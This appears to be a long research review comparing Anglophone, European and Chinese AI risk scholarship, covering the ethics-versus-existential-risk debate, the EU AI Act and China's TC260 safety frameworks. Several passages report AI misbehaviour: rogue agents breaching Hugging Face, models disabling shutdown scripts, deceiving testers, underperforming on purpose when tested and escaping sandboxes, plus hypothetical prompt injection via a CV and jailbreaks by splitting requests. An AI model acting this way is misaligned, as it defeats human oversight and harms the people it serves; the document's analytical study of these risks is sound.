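Critics of such statements said that talk of extinction serves large companies and draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 endorsed both criticisms. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in AI firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

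*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) is a detailed reply to the editorial. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, so a critic who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction has not justified ignoring the risk. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

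One objection to this principle is that it lets anyone demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price answers that leading AI scientists give probabilities that are far from tiny. His argument justifies some early work on extinction, but it does not settle how to divide a fixed budget, which also depends on whether early work reduces the risk and how much good the same money would do elsewhere. Price recommends treating short-term and long-term risks together. Safety researchers also complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument".

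The charge about company interests is harder to assess. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of it, arguing that ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment more simply than talk of extinction does, and that companies also worry publicly about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, accuses AI companies of "safety-washing" by warning of catastrophe and then arguing that they must build the technology before someone less responsible does. It also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who says the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Companies can therefore profit from general talk of catastrophe while discouraging specific findings about their own products.

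### Tests of the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. Both are political scientists in Zurich, so this is European research on an Anglophone public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK.

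Participants read five headlines and short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper style so that what the groups read would differ only in content. Across the three experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

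In the third and largest experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Whichever headlines they had read, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and immediate harms more likely.

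One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). But in the third experiment, the same rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far when it says the experiments refute the whole distraction claim. Critics are mainly concerned with institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A few minutes of reading also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

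Publication figures offer a rough test of the claim about institutions. *Whose Safety?* reports that ethics made up 5% to 7% of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. That counts against the idea that safety displaced ethics. But ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, and it might have grown faster everywhere without competition from safety. A better test would track grants and academic posts over the same years.

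Advocates of work on existential risk also have doubts about warning the public about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign on AI, conclude that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

### What the papers study

Estimates of safety's share of AI research run from 2% to 20%, depending on the definition of safety and the papers searched. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a very broad definition and searched all AI research. *Whose Safety?* counted only work on highly capable systems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a forum post with public data, covers three machine-learning conferences up to 2026. *Brainrot* (2026) applied a broader definition to leading AI conferences.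 *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted generative AI papers from leading companies and American universities, and included work on reliability.

| Source | Papers searched | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 (without NeurIPS 2026) | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
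| *Brainrot* | Leading AI conferences, 2025 | About 12% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | 20% for companies, 14% for universities |

Philosophers also disagree about how to define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the proposal that any project meant to reduce harm from AI should count as safety research. The proposal would make most of AI ethics part of AI safety, but they find that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

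Existential risk accounts for a much smaller share of papers than safety as a whole. None of these counts measures it directly, but two include the number of papers mainly about the topics closest to catastrophe: scheming and deception, controlling AI that resists oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. *Whose Safety?* found 28 such papers, or 1.3% of safety papers and 0.04% of all papers. The forum post's figures add up to 101, or 4.3% of safety papers and 0.18% of all papers.

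These shares probably understate the concern. Interpretability, which means working out how a model produces its answers, is the largest safety topic in both counts, and some people study it because they fear losing control of AI. Counting conference papers also misses much of the work published on LessWrong and company websites. Even so, someone who writes a safety paper does not necessarily study extinction. The typical paper tests or modifies a model, and 93.8% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated measurements. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error.

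Some of the best-known themes of AI ethics are also rare. *Whose Safety?* reports that 42% of ethics papers deal mainly with fairness and discrimination, but only 1.4% with labour and 0.6% with surveillance and policing. The ethics and safety communities differ more clearly in how often they discuss the people harmed. About 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts.

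The relative size of the two communities also depends on definitions. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. *Whose Safety?* found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, partly because it did not count general work on robustness and explanation as safety.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often chains of co-authors connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. Chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities. But the share is nearly as high with shuffled labels, at 52.9%, because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, whatever their subject.

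Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's communities. They had an AI model classify 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories. They then checked all the papers in the rarer categories themselves, along with a sample of the rest.

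About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The researchers classed 95.4% of all papers as "disengaged", which includes those that mention the other field only in passing. Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers did this about four times as often as safety papers (1.48% compared with 0.34%). The public quarrel therefore poorly reflects the literature, in which most authors ignore the other field.

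None of these maps describes Anglophone scholars alone. ETO's *AI safety* counts English-language articles by country from 2019 to 2024, again using a broad definition. The US had 11,829, the UK 2,471, Canada 1,486 and Australia 1,186. Together, these four countries produced at most about 30% of the world total, since articles with authors in more than one country are counted more than once, although some articles lack information on where their authors work. China came second to the US with 6,772. A trend in "English-language safety research" may therefore substantially reflect work by authors in countries such as China and Germany.

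### Why existential risk became so prominent

Philanthropic money helps explain why existential risk is much more visible in public debate than in conference papers. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving has strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and lists existential risk from AI among its top concerns.

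Little of this influence comes through conference papers. In the forum post's data, 120 of about 2,300 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, and 10 credit the next most common philanthropic funder. The share of papers with a link to any known safety organisation or funder fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers without such a link.

The money did more to build organisations that train researchers, test models and inform the public. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI. An earlier study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, identified web forums, careers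 advice, forecasting and prize competitions as important channels through which the safety community recruits members and spreads its ideas. It also describes a large amount of money that came in 2022 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, then went bankrupt.

Online forums let a small group exchange ideas quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI were like three years elsewhere, which makes even a fast conference seem slow. But authors, funders and reviewers often know one another, and ideas get less criticism from outsiders.

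A few laboratories add to the effect. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers in the forum post's data, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. More importantly, leading developers have written policies on when a dangerous capability requires extra safeguards. *Whose Safety?* notes that these policies concentrate on biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, while few set any threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Through these policies, a topic with a few dozen conference papers can affect when a major product is released.

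The same companies are also becoming a source of donations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that important individual donors are heavily invested in AI too. These financial ties give critics a stronger reason to ask about conflicts of interest than they had in 2023, though they don't prove that donors influence results.

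### From "safety" to "security"

In 2025 the American and British governments moved away from the word "safety". At the Paris AI summit in February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a similar list of dangers to study.

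The new priorities favoured research on catastrophic misuse over research on bias. Loss of control stayed on the British agenda, and in July 2025 the renamed institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Australia did not adopt the new vocabulary and announced an "AI Safety Institute" that November. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues also kept its title, although the British institute helps to run its secretariat. Someone who counts the word "safety" in official documents could therefore mistake what was mostly a change of name for a loss of interest in catastrophic risk.

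### The debate in 2026

In 2023, critics could dismiss loss of control as a worry about machines that did not exist. Mitchell and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wrote of "imagined" digital minds, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an ethics paper which argued that real systems often failed to do even what their makers promised. Rapid growth in AI capabilities has since weakened this argument. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, investigated a breach by rogue OpenAI agents of Hugging Face, the AI company that employed Mitchell when she criticised the pause letter. An incident like this is both a loss of control and a present harm, so loss of control can no longer be treated as only a future danger.

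The objection about priorities does not depend on AI being weak. *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, argues that researchers call a harm "catastrophe" or "bias" according to who suffers it, not how severe it is. In its data, none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract. This is partly because the classification instructions put most work on social bias in the ethics category. A separate check that avoids this problem found that only three of the 254 papers focused on race in either field describe the harm in the language of safety.

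It is too early to measure the full effect of the year's capability gains on research, because many papers at the 2026 conferences describe work from 2025. Some organisations have already combined the catastrophic-risk and present-harms agendas. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, brings together more than 50 organisations that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

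Researchers who want to bring the two communities together could start with whose values an AI system should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that seriously combined safety and ethics. About 31% of these dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against deliberate attacks, a common subject in safety research.

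## Reading European research: fundamental rights, privacy and dependence

European lawyers and ethicists who write about AI risk usually start from one person, such as a job applicant or a parent claiming a benefit, and ask which of that person's rights an AI system could infringe. Their work fits fairly well with the common view that Europeans worry about rights and privacy. But much of the evidence for that view comes from the EU's AI Act, which politicians wrote, though scholars influenced it.

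### From data protection to the AI Act

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, as public authorities began putting citizens' records on computers. In 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court halted a national census and ruled that people have a right to decide, in principle, who may use information about them. The court reasoned that privacy protects democracy as well as personal secrets, because people who don't know what the authorities have on file about them may stop exercising other rights, such as the right to protest.

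The EU later wrote data protection into its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The GDPR, in effect since 2018, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. It also requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. European law therefore graded technology by its risk to individuals before the EU had a law on AI.

The case for the AI Act followed the same reasoning. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly refused a job or a public benefit. In a notorious Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality against them. The Dutch government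 resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act.

Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, calls the EU's approach "rights-driven". The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" supports her description. In the text given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the term covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A hiring system that illegally discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. But the Act's first stated purpose is to improve the EU's internal market.

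### Responsible Research and Innovation

European ethicists also have a tradition that deals with technology before it reaches the market. Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) is an EU research policy idea which holds that researchers and companies should take society's needs and values into account while they develop a technology. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025), in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, trace its four dimensions to a 2012 article by Richard Owen and colleagues:

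- **Anticipation:** thinking through possible effects in advance.
- **Inclusion:** giving the public and the people affected a say.
- **Reflexivity:** examining one's own assumptions and motives.
- **Responsiveness:** changing course in the light of what one learns.

Developers who followed responsible research and innovation (RRI) when building a hiring system would talk to job seekers and trade unions before deciding what counts as a good candidate, and would be prepared to drop the product. An ordinary legal check would start later, once the system was finished.

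The Commission funded a research programme based on RRI from 2014 to 2020. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, two Russian philosophers who also criticise RRI's liberal assumptions, report that the idea has almost disappeared from the legal texts of the programme's successor, Horizon Europe. Some European scholars also had doubts about RRI, including the Dutch philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens, who argued that the participants' interests often differ too much for such consultation to succeed.

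The idea still appears in research on AI law. For example, Marchiori and colleagues (2025) draw on RRI to argue that legislation alone cannot govern AI. A search of European grants for "responsible research and innovation" may therefore show a sharp drop after 2020 partly because the funder changed its vocabulary.

### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The Act mainly regulates what people use AI for, so the same image-recognition software could face a ban in one setting and no special rules in another. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

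| Category | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work; collecting faces from the internet for recognition databases | Ban | February 2025 |
| High-risk use | Sorting CVs, marking exams, credit scoring | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | December 2027 |
| High-risk product | A safety component in robot-assisted surgery | Largely the same | August 2028 |
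| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026, with some exceptions |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No special duties | – |
| General-purpose model | The model behind a chatbot | Documentation, plus safety duties for the most powerful models | August 2025 |

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports a delay of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They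 published the first standards in October 2026. Until December 2027, a company that sorts CVs with AI has to comply with data protection and discrimination law but not with the Act's high-risk rules.

The same amendments added a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU's lawmakers justified the ban as protecting victims' dignity, autonomy and private life. It covers purpose-built "nudification" apps and any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, which could include a general chatbot such as Grok.

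A second reform concerns data protection. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) objects that the position would open up personal data for AI training and weaken data protection. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

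### How loss of control entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. Sorting AI by use does not work well for a model that can both write a cover letter and help plan a cyberattack, so the new chapter places duties on the model's developer, regardless of how customers use it.

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models because these models can pose "systemic risk". It defines this as risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a large effect on the EU, either through a model's wide reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble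 mentions help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and difficulty keeping models aligned with human intentions.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Under the code, developers always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also have to consider other possible systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to enforce the chapter since August 2026. European Parliament Research notes that following the code, unlike following an official standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

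This brought the main worries of Anglophone safety researchers into a law with roots in data protection. Some of those researchers helped draft the code. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, chaired the group on reducing technical risks, while Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. The code is therefore poor evidence of a purely European view.

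### One hiring system, two assessments

Suppose a public hospital ranks job applicants with an AI system built on a powerful general-purpose model. The system shortlists 120 of 600 men (20%) and 48 of 400 women (12%). If it had shortlisted women at the same rate as men, 80 women would be on the list, 32 more than there are.

Under the Act, public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The assessor has to identify who is affected, how they could be harmed, who will supervise the system and how people can complain. The gap between men and women would be a central finding. If the system marks applicants down for career breaks, for example, the hospital may be discriminating illegally unless it can justify the criterion. The assessor would also ask whether rejected applicants can find out why they were rejected and whether staff ever overrule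 the ranking. Most private employers are exempt from this assessment, but many would need to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

A catastrophic-risk assessor would begin with the worst plausible outcome. Ranking CVs will not cause mass deaths, so the assessor would pay much more attention to the underlying model than to the hiring task. They would check whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. They would also check what the system can access inside the hospital. If it can send emails and open patient records, an applicant could try to take control of it by hiding instructions in a CV.

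The rights assessor would find the 32 missing women but would have no reason to test the model's knowledge of viruses. The catastrophic-risk assessor could approve a model that discriminates in hospitals across Europe. Both could miss a problem that appears only when thousands of employers use the same model and it rejects the same people everywhere, because each employer sees only its own applicants. A joint research project could start with this problem.

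### The argument over rights and risk

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Some European critics reject this approach to rights. In 2021, the digital rights group Access Now argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. Under the EU Charter, a government that limits a right needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the limit must be necessary and proportionate. A manufacturer, by contrast, reduces a product's hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act applies the manufacturer's method to high-risk AI, including its risks to fundamental rights, and largely leaves the provider to judge what is acceptable.

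In the hospital example, the provider could decide that a gap of eight percentage points is an acceptable remaining risk. But a woman who lost a job because of that gap has the same legal claim whether such cases are common or rare. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung also doubt that the law will protect people as well as promised, because it leaves so many important regulatory tasks to providers.

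Defenders of the Act reply that risk categories make enforcement possible. No authority has enough staff to investigate every AI system, so it needs to know where to look first. Companies can also learn their duties in advance from the categories. Someone who relies on a lawsuit has to wait until the harm has happened, and many rejected applicants never learn that an algorithm was involved. The Act bans some uses outright, and it leaves the GDPR in force, so people keep the rights they already had. Bryson (2025), who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, calls it "rock-solid" in *From Definition to Regulation*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also defends the risk-based model, and warns that regulators who wait often act too late to prevent widespread harm.

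Rights can also conflict. To find out whether a hiring system disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. The 2026 amendments allow more companies to use such data to detect bias when strictly necessary. Some weighing of rights is therefore unavoidable, and the critics have a stronger argument when they question whether a company should do the weighing for its own product.

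European scholars also disagree about how strict the law should be. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendments only provided more time. In *The EU’s AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) fears that deregulation will weaken democratic oversight. In *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025) want Europe to enforce its existing rules firmly.

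### Dependence on foreign and private systems

Many Europeans now worry about who supplies their AI as well as what it does. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis (2025) interpret the Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms. In *The Misaligned Compass*, written for an Irish think tank, Allen describes a fear of falling behind the US and China. He argues that Europe's technological weakness has also caused anxiety about its society and values, and that this has encouraged the EU to pursue "digital sovereignty".

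In February 2020, the European Commission defined technological sovereignty largely as Europe's ability to develop its own key technologies and so depend less on other regions. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) contrasts this with China's older doctrine of cyber sovereignty, which also includes comprehensive control of online content. A European and a Chinese scholar who both call for digital sovereignty may therefore want different things.

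In June 2026, the European Commission presented a European Technological Sovereignty Package. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes it as the EU's first framework to treat chips, cloud and AI infrastructure, and software as parts of one strategy. The paper does not recommend that Europe build everything itself, and it warns that politicians can use talk of sovereignty to justify themselves without making the necessary investments.

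René von Schomberg, a former Commission official who helped develop RRI, argues in *On Technological and Innovation Sovereignty* (2025) that the Act overlooks the risk of depending on AI systems whose workings are opaque, often because private owners keep them secret. In a passage that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina quote, he adds that the Act enforces ethical standards without defining which outcomes society wants.

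The hospital's hiring system could pass every test for bias and still create this dependence. After a few years, the staff might no longer be able to recruit without it, and the supplier could raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. Buying from a European company would not solve the problem if the system remained closed. Von Schomberg favours public investment in AI but is wary of abandoning an open economy, so his proposed remedy differs from national self-sufficiency.

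His criticism of the Act is largely fair. Its definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include some forms of dependence, but dependence is not one of the four risks that the code of practice requires developers to assess in every case. Dependence is also missing from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

### What the law does not reveal about scholars

Readers of European research most often go wrong by inferring scholars' priorities from the AI Act. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted how often the Act and the EU's ethics guidelines mention various principles. Transparency came first with 127 mentions, followed by privacy and data protection with 112, while human oversight had 64. These figures describe official texts, and a law can repeat a word often just because the subject needs many detailed rules.

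*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorted research papers into nine categories based on the Act. The US published the most papers, or tied for the most, in eight of them. China, the UK and Australia followed in the overall count. Only two papers, one from Germany and one from the US, dealt with social scoring, although the ban on it is one of the Act's best known.

The ranking assigns each paper to the corresponding author's country and splits the EU's output between 27 member states, so it does not show that European scholars neglect these topics. Together those states are a major producer of AI research overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts their share of the world's AI papers at about 22% to 23% between 2005 and 2015, when China's share had fallen to 17%, before rising to about 36% by 2025.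 Neither study divides European papers by type of harm, so the claim that European scholars mostly study rights rests on reading their work, not on a count.

The Act excludes purely military and national security uses because member states keep control of national security, so its omission of autonomous weapons is not evidence that European scholars ignore them. A legal focus on privacy is also not unique to Europe. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with countries including the US, China and Russia, and found that enforcement typically concerns data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deception.

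European countries also differ from one another. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising AI companies at the time. In the Netherlands, the benefits scandal made discrimination by public authorities a prominent subject. Swiss scholars count as European here, but Switzerland is outside the EU and has not adopted the Act. Most of this evidence concerns governments and public debate, so it suggests what to look for in each country's research but does not show what its scholars think.

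Some European groups work directly on catastrophic risk, a subject that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* also found in European news. In Paris, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA campaigns for international limits on dangerous AI, and SaferAI rates developers' risk management. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague studies how AI systems interact with one another and with people. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has a research group on AI safety and alignment. A laboratory outside Europe that wants a European partner for work on loss of control would do better to approach one of these groups than a law faculty.

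## Reading Chinese research: content security, controllability and frontier risks

Chinese policy writers and computer scientists focus on different AI risks, so their work is best read separately. Policy writers mostly discuss what AI systems output, how people use them and who is responsible for the results. Computer scientists, often at the same universities, publish on alignment, on ways to get round a model's safeguards, and on the misuse of AI in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. The common view that Chinese scholars worry about forbidden content and controllable systems accurately describes China's binding rules but is a poor guide to its technical papers.

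### What the content rules forbid

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values". They forbid violent, obscene or harmful false content, and material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also prohibit discrimination and protect privacy, so content security partly overlaps with what European lawyers study.

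In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidance on how a company can show that its chatbot complies. The guidance lists 31 risks. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering them and puts at least 1,000 to the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, but it may refuse no more than 5% of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and politics. The 5% limit stops developers from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

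These tests don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons. Under the guidance, companies should watch for AI that could help people write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but the guidance includes no test for this.

Even a high refusal rate would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Suppose a model refuses 98% of forbidden questions, including a blunt request for a nerve agent recipe. The tester still doesn't know whether the model has the knowledge, or whether an attacker could extract it by splitting the request into innocent-looking steps. Weapons evaluators therefore try to defeat the safeguards, then check how much the answers would help someone without training. These checks are especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. Several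 leading Chinese companies release their models with open weights.

In a November 2025 report, the state-affiliated institute CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to a summary in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. A Chinese model described as "safe" may therefore have passed either kind of test. An American model could do well in a weapons evaluation and still fail the Chinese content test.

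"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) has more than one meaning too. It can mean that people can stop or correct an AI system, or that the state can supervise whoever supplies it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) connect these two meanings in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, where they list among the Communist Party's concerns the fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's. In the phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), the word means not depending on foreign suppliers for technology. A Chinese article on controllable AI could therefore be about loss of control, censorship or technological sovereignty.

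### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework shows more fully which dangers Chinese policy experts recognise. CAC guided the work, and Sheehan and Singer report that leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version. The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. He made the comparison in a state television interview, which 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

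The first version, which TC260 published on 9 September 2024, already included frontier risks. It separated risks inherent in the technology, such as bias and weak protection against attacks, from risks in its use. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists four areas of use: networks, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. The last entry under ethics, on uncontrollable AI, described a future in which AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A short entry on dual-use technology covered weapons.

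The second version, from September 2025, went further on several dangers:

- **Weapons:** TC260 warned that terrorists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI. It proposed that developers remove sensitive material on these subjects from training data.
- **Open models:** For the first time in an authoritative Chinese document, according to Sheehan and Singer, the text discussed the risks of models with open weights. Faults in one model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can train malicious versions.
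- **Work:** A vague remark in the first version about changing views of employment became a warning that demand for traditional labour could fall significantly.
- **Loss of control:** A new appendix put human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers" to shut systems down in extreme situations.

The legal scholar Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Sheehan and Singer quote him as writing that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations".

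TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The biggest additions are separate categories for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using other software) and robots, and a long appendix on managing the risks of agents. Another category covers AI's effect on cybersecurity, including agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

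The most revealing change is that TC260 now describes some loss-of-control behaviour as a fault in present models, while still listing escape from human control among AI's wider consequences for society. These models may obtain system access without permission, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. In the preface, TC260 also warns about AI that improves itself, and asks whether its speed and direction could go beyond what people can foresee and control.

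| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | First principle in a new appendix; emergency shutdown | Also a fault in existing models; warning about self-improving AI |
| Agents and robots | No separate categories | No separate categories | One category each, plus an appendix on agents |
| Open models | Little discussion | Spread of faults; malicious retraining | Safeguards that users can remove; banned uses |
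| Grading | General idea only | Five risk levels | Grading principles in an appendix |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's five risk levels, which run from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on how capable it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A more capable system in a toy could rank below a less capable one that runs a power grid.

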